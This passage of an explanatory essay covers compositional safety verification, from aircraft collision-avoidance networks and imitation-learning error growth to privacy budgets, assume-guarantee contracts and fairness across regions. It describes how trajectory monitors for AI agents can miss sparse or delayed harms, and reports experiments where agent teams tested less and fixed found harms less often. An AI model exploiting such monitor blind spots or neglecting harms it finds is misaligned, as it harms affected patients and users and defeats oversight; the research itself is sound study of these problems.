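Julian and Kochenderfer saw the effect when they gave both aircraft the same speed. Because of the accumulated error, their program let the other aircraft come closer on each step than it really could, and eventually marked a collision. Such a result doesn't show whether the real system is safe. Bak and Tran's search avoids this accumulation of error because it is exact for the system with rounding. With the same fixed speeds that HorizontalCAS uses, it proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute on a large server.

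But some of the failures were real, and they resemble the obstacle example. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the pilot to react up to three seconds late, VerticalCAS could reach a collision by repeatedly reversing its advice. It told the pilot to descend while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction to climb, then switched back to "climb". Each advisory made sense for the position at the time. Forbidding a second reversal removed the collisions. This rule works because it adds the number of past reversals to the state on which the system bases its advice.

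If an invariant is already known, errors don't grow from step to step, because the checker only has to bound a single step from each state. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, apply this to a vertical collision avoidance system with larger networks. Earlier researchers had proved an invariant for an idealised controller, along with a rule for which advisories are safe in each of its states. Teuber and colleagues then checked whether the networks always obey that rule. The check involves only the networks' inputs and outputs, but passing it guarantees safety for unlimited time.

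Teuber and colleagues tested eight networks, one for each previous advisory, against an aircraft in level flight. Only two obeyed the rule everywhere. In one violation, the system told the pilot to climb and then switched to a strong descent, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. This does not contradict the proof for VerticalCAS, because the networks are different and the encounters start differently. Teuber and colleagues allow an encounter to start in any state of the invariant, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer start it only at the edge of the area the system monitors.

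### Small chances of failure

Many policies have not been proved safe, so testers estimate how often a step fails. If each step fails independently with probability 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 steps fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A tester who approved every step because of its low failure rate would therefore approve a system that fails in most 1,000-step runs.

Steps are rarely independent, but the *union bound* applies however their failures are related. It states that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. For 100 steps at 0.1% each, it gives 10%, close to the 9.5% for independent steps. For 1,000 steps it gives 100%, which is uninformative. The bound cannot be improved without knowing how the failures are related, since the total could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the same runs fail at every step, to 100%, if every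 run fails at exactly one step. Holding each of the 1,000 steps to at most 0.001% guarantees a total of at most 1%.

The numbers in this sum must apply to the states the system itself reaches. That condition often fails for *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions in the states the expert visited. Suppose the copy errs in 0.1% of those states and each bad step loses one point. If it recovered at once from every mistake, it would lose 0.1 points on average over 100 steps. But a mistake can take it into states the expert never visited, where it may do anything. A mistake at the first step can spoil all 100 steps, one at the second step can spoil 99, and so on. The expected loss can be as high as 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 5.05 points.

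In general, a learner with an error rate of ε can lose about εH²/2 points over H steps, so doubling the length of a run can quadruple the loss. Ross and Bagnell proved such a bound in 2010. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to recover from a mistake. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Ross and Bagnell also showed that for behaviour cloning, the error rate alone does not guarantee slower growth.

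Actual losses can be smaller or larger, depending on the system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that losses grow at most quadratically with the number of steps when states and actions are discrete, and that a different training objective can remove this dependence. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially, even if the physical system is stable. A deviation of 1 millimetre that grows by 10% per step reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

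The same work finds that expert data with good coverage avoid this growth. In such data, the expert also demonstrates what to do away from the ideal route. This serves much the same purpose as checking every state in an invariant, not just those on the expected path.

### Budgets that add up

When each step uses up part of a fixed allowance, a checker can record and add the amounts. Differential privacy is a well-understood example. Suppose a hospital adds random noise to each answer it gives to statistical questions about its patients. This method has a privacy loss of at most ε if adding or removing any one patient changes the probability of every possible answer by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so a single answer reveals very little about whether a particular person is in the data.

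Suppose the hospital answers two questions, with losses of at most ε₁ and ε₂. The probability of a pair of answers is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Adding or removing a patient changes the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it changes their product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). The losses add up even if the person asking chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. Ten questions at 0.1 each can have a total loss of 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7. A hundred such questions can have a total loss of 10, which gives patients almost no protection because it allows a factor of about 22,000.

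The rule "every answer has a loss of at most 0.1" therefore does not limit the total loss. Someone can ask the same question 100 times and average away most of the noise. The hospital can instead set a total budget of 1, subtract the loss of each answer, and stop when the next answer's loss would exceed what is left. The state now includes the running total, so the hospital can check the invariant "the total never exceeds 1" one answer at a time.

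If the hospital splits its patients into wards that do not overlap, and answers one question about each ward with a privacy loss of at most 0.1, the total loss is still at most 0.1, because adding or removing a patient affects only one answer. A limit on privacy loss can therefore be checked group by group when the people are divided into fixed, separate groups, but the losses from repeated questions about the same people add up.

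### Language model agents

An AI agent may take dozens of actions in one task, and each can look harmless on its own. For example, an agent might copy customer records into a working folder and much later upload the folder to a public website. Both actions are routine, but together they expose the records. Similarly, it takes a combination of actions to break the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file.

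Several evaluations from 2026 therefore assess *trajectories*, the complete records of an agent's actions and their results. *ATBench* (2026) contains 1,000 long trajectories. It tests whether other models can recognise and diagnose the dangerous ones, so its scores do not measure how often agents misbehave. *StepGuard* (2026) trains models to judge individual steps, but also tests them on whole trajectories, including those in ATBench.

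*TRACE* (2026) points out that signs of harm in a long record can be sparse, delayed or buried in harmless material, so a monitor that checks only one part, or only the final answer, may miss them. Its method is designed to retain and combine this scattered evidence.

*PASTABench* (2026) points out that a verdict on a completed trajectory also comes too late to prevent anything, and criticises step-by-step scoring for ignoring how risk accumulates. It uses 1,139 trajectories to test monitors that must decide at every step whether to intervene, and it scores when they intervene as well as whether they do.

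Such a monitor needs some record of the past. For the rule about files and the network, it only needs to record whether the agent has read a file. With that fact in the state, the monitor can judge each new action separately. For a broad requirement such as "do not harm the customer", it is much less clear which facts the monitor would need to keep. The monitor can reread the whole history at every step, but then it faces the problem that *TRACE* describes.

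## Safety of systems built from several components

Engineers often divide a system into components, such as a sensor and a controller, and check each one separately instead of dividing the system's inputs into regions. This is called *compositional verification*. The two approaches are closely related because each component's outputs determine which region of inputs the next component receives.

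Suppose a sensor measures the temperature of a water tank once a minute, and a controller switches the heater off for the next minute if the reading is 88 or more. The heater can warm the water by at most 5 °C per minute, and the water must never exceed 95 °C. If the sensor reports degrees Celsius and is never off by more than 2, each minute of heating starts with the water below 90 °C, so the water stays below 95 °C.

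A Celsius sensor is safe with a Celsius controller, and a Fahrenheit sensor is safe with a controller that switches the heater off at 190 °F (about 88 °C). But if we connect the Celsius sensor to the Fahrenheit controller, the heater is still on when the water boils, because the reading is only 100. Parts from two safe systems can therefore form an unsafe one, so separate pass-or-fail checks on sensors and controllers cannot accept every safe combination and reject every unsafe one.

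### Assumptions and guarantees

As with invariants, we can get separate checks back by fixing something in advance. A *contract* states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, state the simplest *assume-guarantee* rule for two components M₁ and M₂:

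1. M₁ guarantees the property P whenever the assumption A holds.
2. M₂ guarantees A.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P.

In the tank, M₁ is the controller with its heater, M₂ is the sensor, and P is the limit of 95 °C. The assumption A is that every reading is within 2 °C of the true temperature, which defines a region of the controller's possible inputs. When the water is at 90 °C, the region contains readings from 88 to 92 °C. The first check shows that the controller keeps the water within the limit if the readings stay in this region, and the second shows that the sensor's readings always do.

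Once A is fixed, we can replace the sensor with any other that meets A without rechecking the controller. However, a Celsius contract rejects the Fahrenheit pair, although that pair is safe. The sensor must also be able to meet A, and A must be enough to make the controller safe. If the best available sensor can be off by 3 °C, the water might reach 96 °C, and we have to lower the cut-off to 87 °C.

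### When each component relies on the other

Suppose steam ruins the sensor if the water gets hotter than 95 °C. The sensor then guarantees accurate readings only if the controller keeps the water cool enough, and the controller guarantees that only if the readings are accurate. *A Logical View of Composition* points out that, in general, two such conditional guarantees don't imply that the readings are accurate and the water stays cool. If the sensor fails and the water boils, both guarantees are still true, because neither condition was met.

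The argument becomes valid if each guarantee depends only on earlier steps:

- The temperature is at most 95 °C at each step, provided that all earlier readings were accurate.
- The reading is accurate at each step, provided that the temperature was at most 95 °C at all earlier steps.

No steps come before the first, so both guarantees hold there unconditionally. They therefore hold at the second step, then at the third, and so on, so neither component can be the first to fail.

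Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a rule of this kind in 1981. Abadi and Lamport point out in *Conjoining Specifications* that the plain form "if the environment meets E, the system meets M" permits a system to break M first, as long as the environment breaks E later. They therefore require M to stay true at least one step longer than E.

This step-by-step argument works for safety properties, whose violations happen at a definite moment. It fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen. For example, two programs might each wait for a message from the other before sending their own. Each is guaranteed to send eventually if the other does, but neither ever sends anything.

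Maier proves in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that if a compositional circular rule never yields a false conclusion, it cannot prove every true one.

### TaxiNet

To use the rule, someone has to show that M₂ guarantees A. This is hard if M₂ consists of a camera and a neural network, as it does in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

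Nobody can specify which pictures the camera will produce. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore worked out the assumption from the rest of the system:

1. They modelled the controller and the aircraft with a finite number of positions and headings, and confirmed that the aircraft is safe if every estimate is correct.
2. They then allowed the estimates to take any value at any step, however wrong.
3. A program worked backwards from the violations and forbade each estimate that would make one unavoidable. The sequences of estimates that remained formed the assumption.

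This is the *weakest* possible assumption, because a camera and network satisfy it exactly when the complete system is safe.

The coarsest model has three positions and three headings. An aircraft near the right edge and pointing right must turn left at once. TaxiNet's estimate is acceptable if it is correct, but also if it is "right edge, pointing straight" or "centre, pointing right", because the controller turns left in those cases too. The program derives such a list of acceptable estimates for each state in which a wrong estimate could be fatal. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that if the network's estimates are always on these lists, the aircraft is always safe. This reduces a requirement on whole journeys to a single-input property of the camera and network.

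TaxiNet does not satisfy it. On the 11,108 images used to calculate the model's error rates, the network recognises the right-edge position 60% of the time and the rightward heading 52% of the time. If these errors are independent, as in the model, both estimates are correct only 31% of the time. The pair of estimates is on the list 74% of the time, so the list is much easier to satisfy than full accuracy, but in the other 26% of cases the aircraft breaks a safety limit at the next step.

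Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also used the assumption as a run-time monitor. A taxiing aircraft doesn't know its true position, so the monitor has to rely on a stricter assumption about the estimates alone. With 303 possible estimates, this assumption had only 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model of the controller and aircraft, and the program derived it in 82 seconds. A model checker confirmed that the monitored system never breaks either limit. However, the monitor achieves this by aborting whenever the estimates leave the permitted sequences, and the probability of an abort approaches 100% as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

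### Adding up risk when the contract fails

If a network breaks its contract, the rule doesn't show how dangerous the system is. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and TaxiNet with a table of error rates, from which a model checker can compute the probability of a violation. The paper also tests a guard that rejects pictures the network is less likely to get right, and 82.1% of the pictures passed. The probability calculation assumes that the mix of pictures stays the same over time, which is doubtful for an aircraft that taxis by day and night.

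Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, separated the pictures by lighting. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright pictures but only 54% of dark ones. They then calculated the risk for two stretches of 20 steps each, when the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead:

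| Lighting | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row pools all the pictures, as the earlier study did. Pooling overstates the risk tenfold in bright light and understates it by almost half in the dark.

The risk in the second stretch depends on where the first one leaves the aircraft, so one failure rate per stretch would not be enough to calculate these figures. Watson and colleagues instead use a table for each stretch that gives, for every starting state, the probability of an error and the probability of ending in each of the other states. Multiplying these tables in order gives the risk for any sequence of stretches. The order matters, probably because a bright stretch brings the aircraft closer to the centre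 before the dark one begins.

If the order of the stretches is unknown, one can look for a set of probability distributions over states such that any type of stretch that starts in the set also ends in it. If every stretch that starts in this set has an error probability of at most ε, then k stretches in any order have a total error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ten stretches at 5% each, this is about 40%.

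### Two theorems about safe agents that are unsafe together

Two theoretical works from 2026 prove that checking AI agents one at a time cannot establish the safety of a group. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes each agent by its set of capabilities and uses rules to define which capabilities together produce new ones. For example, if one agent can read customer records and another can publish web pages, together they can leak the records. The *closure* of a set of capabilities contains everything that can be reached from it by applying the rules repeatedly, and a set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

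Spera's theorem states that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. The proof is the example just given, which has two harmless capabilities, one forbidden capability and one rule. In this model, removing capabilities from a safe set never makes it unsafe, but adding them can. If every rule needed only one capability, the union of safe sets would always be safe, because any chain of rules that ended in a leak would start from a single capability, and an agent with that capability could already cause the leak alone.

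The theorem assumes that agents pool all their capabilities and never use them up. If we also know all the rules, checking the whole group is easy, because a program can compute the closure of the combined set in time proportional to the size of the rules. We can also quickly recognise a *minimal* unsafe set, one that becomes safe when any capability is removed. We compute the closure of the set, then remove each capability in turn and compute it again. Spera's claim that this problem is coNP-complete, and so very probably infeasible for large systems, therefore appears to be mistaken. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still be slow, because there may be exponentially many.

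Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs of agents with several tools contained a step that needed more than one capability at once. This suggests that such requirements are common, but the figure doesn't measure how many runs were dangerous.

In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) consider agents that run programs and send each other numbers. An agent is safe in isolation if it never runs a dangerous program when it works alone, whatever its initial input. Suppose sender 1 always sends the number 1 and sender 2 always sends the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it gets a 1, and receiver 2 does so if it gets a 2. All four agents are safe in isolation, because the senders run no programs and the receivers get no messages.

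Franco and Gershenson prove that any list of approved agents that includes both members of every safe pair also includes both members of an unsafe pair. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 with receiver 1, so the list must include all four. It then also approves sender 1 with receiver 1, which is unsafe. This is the splicing test applied to agents instead of regions. The same argument ruled out checking thermometers and heater controllers separately.

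### What contracts can restore

The theorem rules out a list that accepts every safe pair and no unsafe one, but a contract can still provide a list that accepts some of the safe pairs and no unsafe ones. Under the contract "the only message is 2", sender 2 and receiver 1 both pass, while sender 1 and receiver 2 fail. Every safe pair passes under some contract, such as one that permits only the messages the two agents exchange. The safe pairs are therefore a union of local properties, one for each contract, just as the safe policies were a union of local properties, one for each invariant.

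The example also depends on a weak test. A receiver tested alone never gets a message, so the test leaves out the region of inputs that a partner can produce. A tester who tried every possible message would find both receivers dangerous.

But testing each agent on every message is still not always enough. Franco and Gershenson also construct a pair of agents in which the first runs a harmless program and the second runs another harmless program on the result. Together, the two programs compute exactly what a dangerous program would. A monitor that covers only one of the agents would find nothing to block, so a contract has to restrict which results the agents may pass on.

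Spera argues that the theorem differs from ordinary contract failures because both agents work correctly. However, the contract could require the first agent to remove names and addresses before passing records on, so that publishing them leaks nothing. This requires someone to foresee the dangerous combination and to have authority over both agents, which may be difficult if they belong to different companies.

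The alternative is to check the whole group as one large agent. If each agent has limited memory and can be in N situations, n agents have up to Nⁿ combinations. Three agents with 1,000 situations each can have a billion. Franco and Gershenson prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete even if each agent is simple enough to check completely in a fixed amount of time, so it is probably infeasible for large groups.

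### Experiments with teams of agents

Group results can differ greatly even when counts of the agents' individual choices are almost the same. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents in each group chose whether to send their requests to option A or elsewhere. All nine saw the same number in one condition and different numbers in the other, but the full set of prompts across the 24 groups was the same in both conditions. With the model Sol, 160 of 216 requests went to A in the first condition and 158 in the second. Yet no group completed all eight jobs in the first condition, while nine groups did in the second.

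In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that behaves responsibly alone also does so in a team. In one task, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient.

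In one condition, a single agent did the whole task, and in the other, a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

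Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams tested the complete program on real data less often than single agents did, and less often fixed the harm they found. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting statistically for testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model that labelled these behaviours had been told how each run ended. The link was much weaker on the news task.

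Having agents review each other's modules did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any module, raised the team's score by 26 points. A document of safety requirements for the whole system added 15 points alone, and the two together added 32. The document resembles a contract, but the lead could also check whether the finished program met it. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family.

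In that experiment all agents shared a task. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share something scarce. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that served every user, across 77 scenarios in four settings. For Claude Opus 5, three of the settings gave these results, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

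| Shared resource | Team | Coordinator | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for merging code | 81% | 92% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | Stricter instructions for booking urgent patients |

The clinic team reached 95.3% with the booking instructions, well above the coordinator, which did not have them. Larger teams did worse with the computing budget, partly because many agents never acted. For GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, the share of agents that acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

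In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did. In 94 to 99% of completed team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it in time in only 47 to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with Opus 5. The request was fulfilled in 45.5% of reruns without any change, 47.4% when only a lead could place the order, and 73.1% when the order was blocked until the agent had read all its messages.

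## Group fairness: combining results from separate populations

A team of agents can fail because its members affect one another, but a requirement about rates can fail even if the regions have no contact. For example, two branches of a bank that never communicate may each accept men and women at the same rate, yet the bank as a whole may accept men at a much higher rate.

*Group fairness* compares such rates between whole groups, whereas individual fairness compares two similar people. Its simplest form, *demographic parity*, requires two groups to receive the positive decision at the same rate. The regions are often populations that different organisations serve, such as each bank's customers or each hospital's patients, and the organisations may not be allowed to share their records.

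### Fair regions, unfair total

Suppose a lender has two branches. The first accepts 80% of applicants from both groups and the second accepts 20% of both, so each satisfies demographic parity exactly. But most of group A applies to the first branch and most of group B to the second:

| Branch | A applied | A accepted | B applied | B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
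| Second | 10 | 2 (20%) | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| Both | 100 | 74 (74%) | 100 | 26 (26%) |

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, use the same figures for a college with two departments. They also prove that even if every region is perfectly fair, the overall gap can come arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points.

Stricter regional checks can't solve the problem without rejecting fair systems. A lender that accepts 80% of each group at both branches satisfies overall parity, and so does one that accepts 20%. The lender in the table splices one branch from each and violates overall parity, so the property fails the splicing test.

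Conversely, a lender can accept both groups at the same rate overall even though neither branch does. Suppose each branch has 100 applicants from each group. The first accepts 60% of A and 40% of B, and the second accepts 40% of A and 60% of B. The lender then accepts half of each group overall.

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, study the two kinds of gap in *federated learning*, where several organisations train one model without showing each other their data. They separate three sources of unfairness, each of which has a pure example with two banks of equal size:

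| Source | Who gets a loan | Gap within each bank | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Men at both banks, no women | 100 points | 100 points |
| Redundant | Everyone at a bank with 90% men, no one at a bank with 90% women | 0 | 80 points |
| Masked | Men at one bank, women at the other, with equal numbers of each at both | 100 points | 0 |

Real systems usually contain all three parts. Reducing the gap within each bank does not reduce the redundant part, and reducing the overall gap does not reduce the masked part. *LoGoFair* (2025) makes the same point about methods that target only one of the two gaps.

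Hamman and Dutta note that a shared model is ultimately used at each bank, so a customer has reason to care about the gap at their own bank. A regulator may care more about access to loans across the country. A model can always close both gaps, for instance by accepting a random half of all applicants, but its decisions are then useless. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore treats both requirements as constraints in a single optimisation problem. Hamman and Dutta use a similar method to calculate the best accuracy any model could reach under given limits on the two gaps.

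### Simpson's paradox and the Berkeley admissions

Statisticians call this kind of disagreement *Simpson's paradox*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that appears, disappears or reverses when we divide a population into parts. In early data on Covid-19, for example, a larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. Italy's cases included more people from the age groups most at risk of dying.

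The best-known example concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, give the figures for the fall of 1973, when 12,763 people applied to 101 departments. Berkeley admitted about 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women. Peter Bickel and two colleagues investigated in 1975 and found no general pattern of departments favouring men. Women had tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. The six largest departments show the effect:

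| Department | Men applying | Admitted | Women applying | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

About 51% of these men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) remove the effect of this difference by weighting each department's admission rate by its share of all applicants, for both sexes. The weighted averages are 39% for men and 43% for women. The women's lead comes entirely from department A, where only 108 women applied. If it had admitted women at the same rate as men, both averages would be 39%.

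Bickel and his colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had shown no pattern of discrimination. The statistician William Kruskal objected that a comparison within departments can mislead if a hidden factor affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose that women with average grades avoid a department, while men with the same grades apply. The women who apply are then better qualified than the men, so a committee that admits both at the same rate may be holding women to a higher standard.

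Bhadane and colleagues derive a test that allows for such hidden factors. Suppose the committees ignore sex, and imagine where each applicant would have applied as a man and as a woman. Department D would then never admit someone as a man whom it would reject as a woman. Therefore, the share of all men who apply to D and get in, plus the share of all women who apply to D and don't, cannot exceed 100%. A total above 100%, either here or with the sexes swapped, would prove discrimination.

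But at Berkeley, the largest possible total in any of the six departments is about 44%, for department C, so the total would stay below 100% even if every committee had admitted all the men and rejected all the women. Bhadane and colleagues prove that the data give no further constraints in a case like this. So if we allow for any hidden factor, these admission figures alone cannot show that the committees discriminated. We would need evidence about the applicants' qualifications to go further.

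Sources also disagree about whether the department is the right unit of comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends it for judging the committees. An employer who rejects a candidate for lacking a qualification has not discriminated merely because earlier discrimination kept the candidate from getting it. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), which discusses European non-discrimination law, accordingly recommends reporting demographic parity conditional on factors such as the department. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that the outcome may still be unfair if upbringing and schooling steer women towards crowded and poorly funded fields, as Bickel and his colleagues believed they do. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the question of discrimination at Berkeley "far from resolved".

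The two comparisons measure different things, and an auditor has to decide which one to use before choosing the regions. Otherwise, someone who wants a system to pass can divide the population until each region contains only men or only women, so that no region can fail.

### When regional parity implies overall parity

In both the lending example and the Berkeley case, the two groups are spread over the regions in different proportions. If the proportions are the same, parity in every region implies parity overall.

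To prove this, let pᵢ be the share of group A that belongs to region i, and let qᵢ be the same share for group B. Suppose every region passes, so that region i accepts both groups at the same rate rᵢ. Overall, the system accepts A at the rate Σpᵢrᵢ and B at the rate Σqᵢrᵢ, which leaves a gap of

Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)rᵢ.

If pᵢ = qᵢ in every region, the gap is zero whatever the regional rates are.

The condition is also necessary if we want a guarantee for every system. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so if they differ anywhere, some region has a larger share of group A than of group B. A system that accepts everyone in that region and no one elsewhere passes every regional check but favours group A overall.

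Even when both groups are split between the branches in the same proportions, overall fairness does not imply that each branch is fair. In the example with rates of 60% and 40%, half of each group belonged to each branch, and the overall figures looked fair although both branches were unfair.

Random assignment makes the proportions roughly equal in large samples, which is one reason medical trials assign patients to treatments at random. In populations that form by themselves, like the customers of a branch, the proportions may differ widely. But if we know the shares, we can calculate the largest overall gap they can produce. When every region is fair, it is the sum of pᵢ − qᵢ over the regions where this difference is positive. For the lender in the first table, this is 90% − 10% = 80 points, and the actual gap was 48. If the regions are only approximately fair, with gaps of at most α,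 the overall gap is at most α plus this sum.

Wang and colleagues prove a similar but looser bound, which depends on how far the ratio of A to B in any region differs from the overall ratio. Suppose each group has 100 people, with 55 of A and 45 of B in one region and the rest in the other. If both regions are fair, their bound limits the overall gap to about 22 points, while the sum above limits it to 10. With the first table's counts of 90 and 10, their bound is far above 100 points, so it gives no information.

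Another solution is to fix the acceptance rate in advance. If every region must accept 50% of each group, the overall rates are also 50%, however people are distributed among regions. A small tolerance also works. If every regional rate for either group lies between 48% and 52%, the overall rates do too, so the gap between groups is at most 4 percentage points. As with invariants and contracts, a common standard makes separate checks sufficient but rejects some acceptable systems. For example, a branch with unusually creditworthy customers would have to turn away half of them.

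### Reporting counts

Auditors can avoid all these conditions if the regions report counts in place of verdicts. In region i, let Aᵢ be the number of people from group A and aᵢ the number of them who receive the positive decision, and let Bᵢ and bᵢ be the same numbers for group B. If the regions don't overlap, the overall gap is exactly

Σaᵢ/ΣAᵢ − Σbᵢ/ΣBᵢ.

The two branches of the lender report (72, 90, 8, 10) and (2, 10, 18, 90). The sum is (74, 100, 26, 100), so the gap is 74% − 26% = 48 points. Nobody has to reveal a single application. (If the regions overlap, some people are counted twice, and the formula can give the wrong answer.)

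The four counts must stay separate until the end. Each branch has a gap of zero, so any average of the gaps is zero too. Averaging the acceptance rates also misses the overall gap, because the average of 80% and 20% is 50% for both groups. Wang and colleagues prove that no fixed weighting of the regional gaps always gives the overall gap.

Each region can report a single number that can be added to the others, provided that it first learns the overall size of both groups. Region i reports aᵢ/ΣAᵢ − bᵢ/ΣBᵢ. The first branch contributes 72/100 − 8/100 = 64 points and the second 2/100 − 18/100 = −16 points, which gives an overall gap of 48 points. Wang and colleagues use these contributions to train a shared model that is fair overall, since each organisation can work out how a change to the model would alter its own contribution. This works even if an organisation serves only one of the groups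 and so has no regional gap to measure.

Counts are also useful for auditing language models. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Swiss university EPFL, considers auditors such as hospitals and employers. Each has some realistic test queries, but they are too few or too unrepresentative for a reliable audit, and often too sensitive to share. The researchers simulated 20 auditors who tested whether the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct flags online comments as toxic equally often when they mention different groups. In one comparison, it flagged 20.8% of comments that mentioned Christians and 43.6% of those that mentioned Muslims, a gap of about 23 percentage points.

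The researchers then varied how much the auditors' collections of comments differed. When the collections were nearly alike, the middle 90% of the auditors' individual estimates of the gap covered a range of 0.14. When the collections differed most, the range was 1.81. A gap can only lie between −1 and 1, so those individual estimates were almost useless for judging the model. Many auditors even found a gap in the wrong direction. Taking the mean or median of the estimates doesn't solve this, because it gives every auditor the same weight for both groups, however few members of a group that auditor has tested.

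Adding up the counts gave exactly the result that a single auditor with all the comments would have obtained, however different the collections were. This follows from the formula, so it holds for any model and any data. But the combined collection may not resemble the comments the model will receive in use. If all 20 auditors had left out the same kind of comment, the combined collection would have lacked it too.

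### Error rates, calibration, means and medians

Demographic parity ignores whether decisions were correct. *Equalized odds* accounts for this by requiring two groups to have the same rate of positive decisions among people whose true outcome is positive, and also among people whose true outcome is negative. A lender satisfies it by approving applicants who would repay at the same rate in both groups, and likewise for applicants who would not.

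Equalized odds is demographic parity applied twice, once for each true outcome, so regional verdicts fail to combine for the same reason. The fix is also the same, except that we need each region's four counts separately for each outcome, making eight in total. These counts can be hard to get. Biswas and colleagues could measure demographic parity from the model's answers alone, but they point out that equalized odds requires knowing the right answer to every query. A bank, for example, rarely finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

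If a model is *calibrated* for a group in every region, it is calibrated for that group overall. A model that predicts repayment is calibrated for a group if 70% of the members who receive a score of 70% repay, and likewise for every other score. Suppose that 100 members of the group receive this score in one region and 20 in another, and that 70 and 14 of them repay. Overall, 84 of 120 repay, or 70%. The overall repayment rate at each score is a weighted average of the regional rates, so it equals the score if every regional rate does, and it is within 5 points of the score if every regional rate is.

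Demographic parity lacks such a fixed target, because it compares the groups only with each other. The requirement that Wang and colleagues call "well-calibration" has the same weakness. It requires accepted members of both groups to repay equally often. If 80% of accepted applicants repay at one branch and 20% at the other, both branches can pass while the lender as a whole fails, as in the first table.

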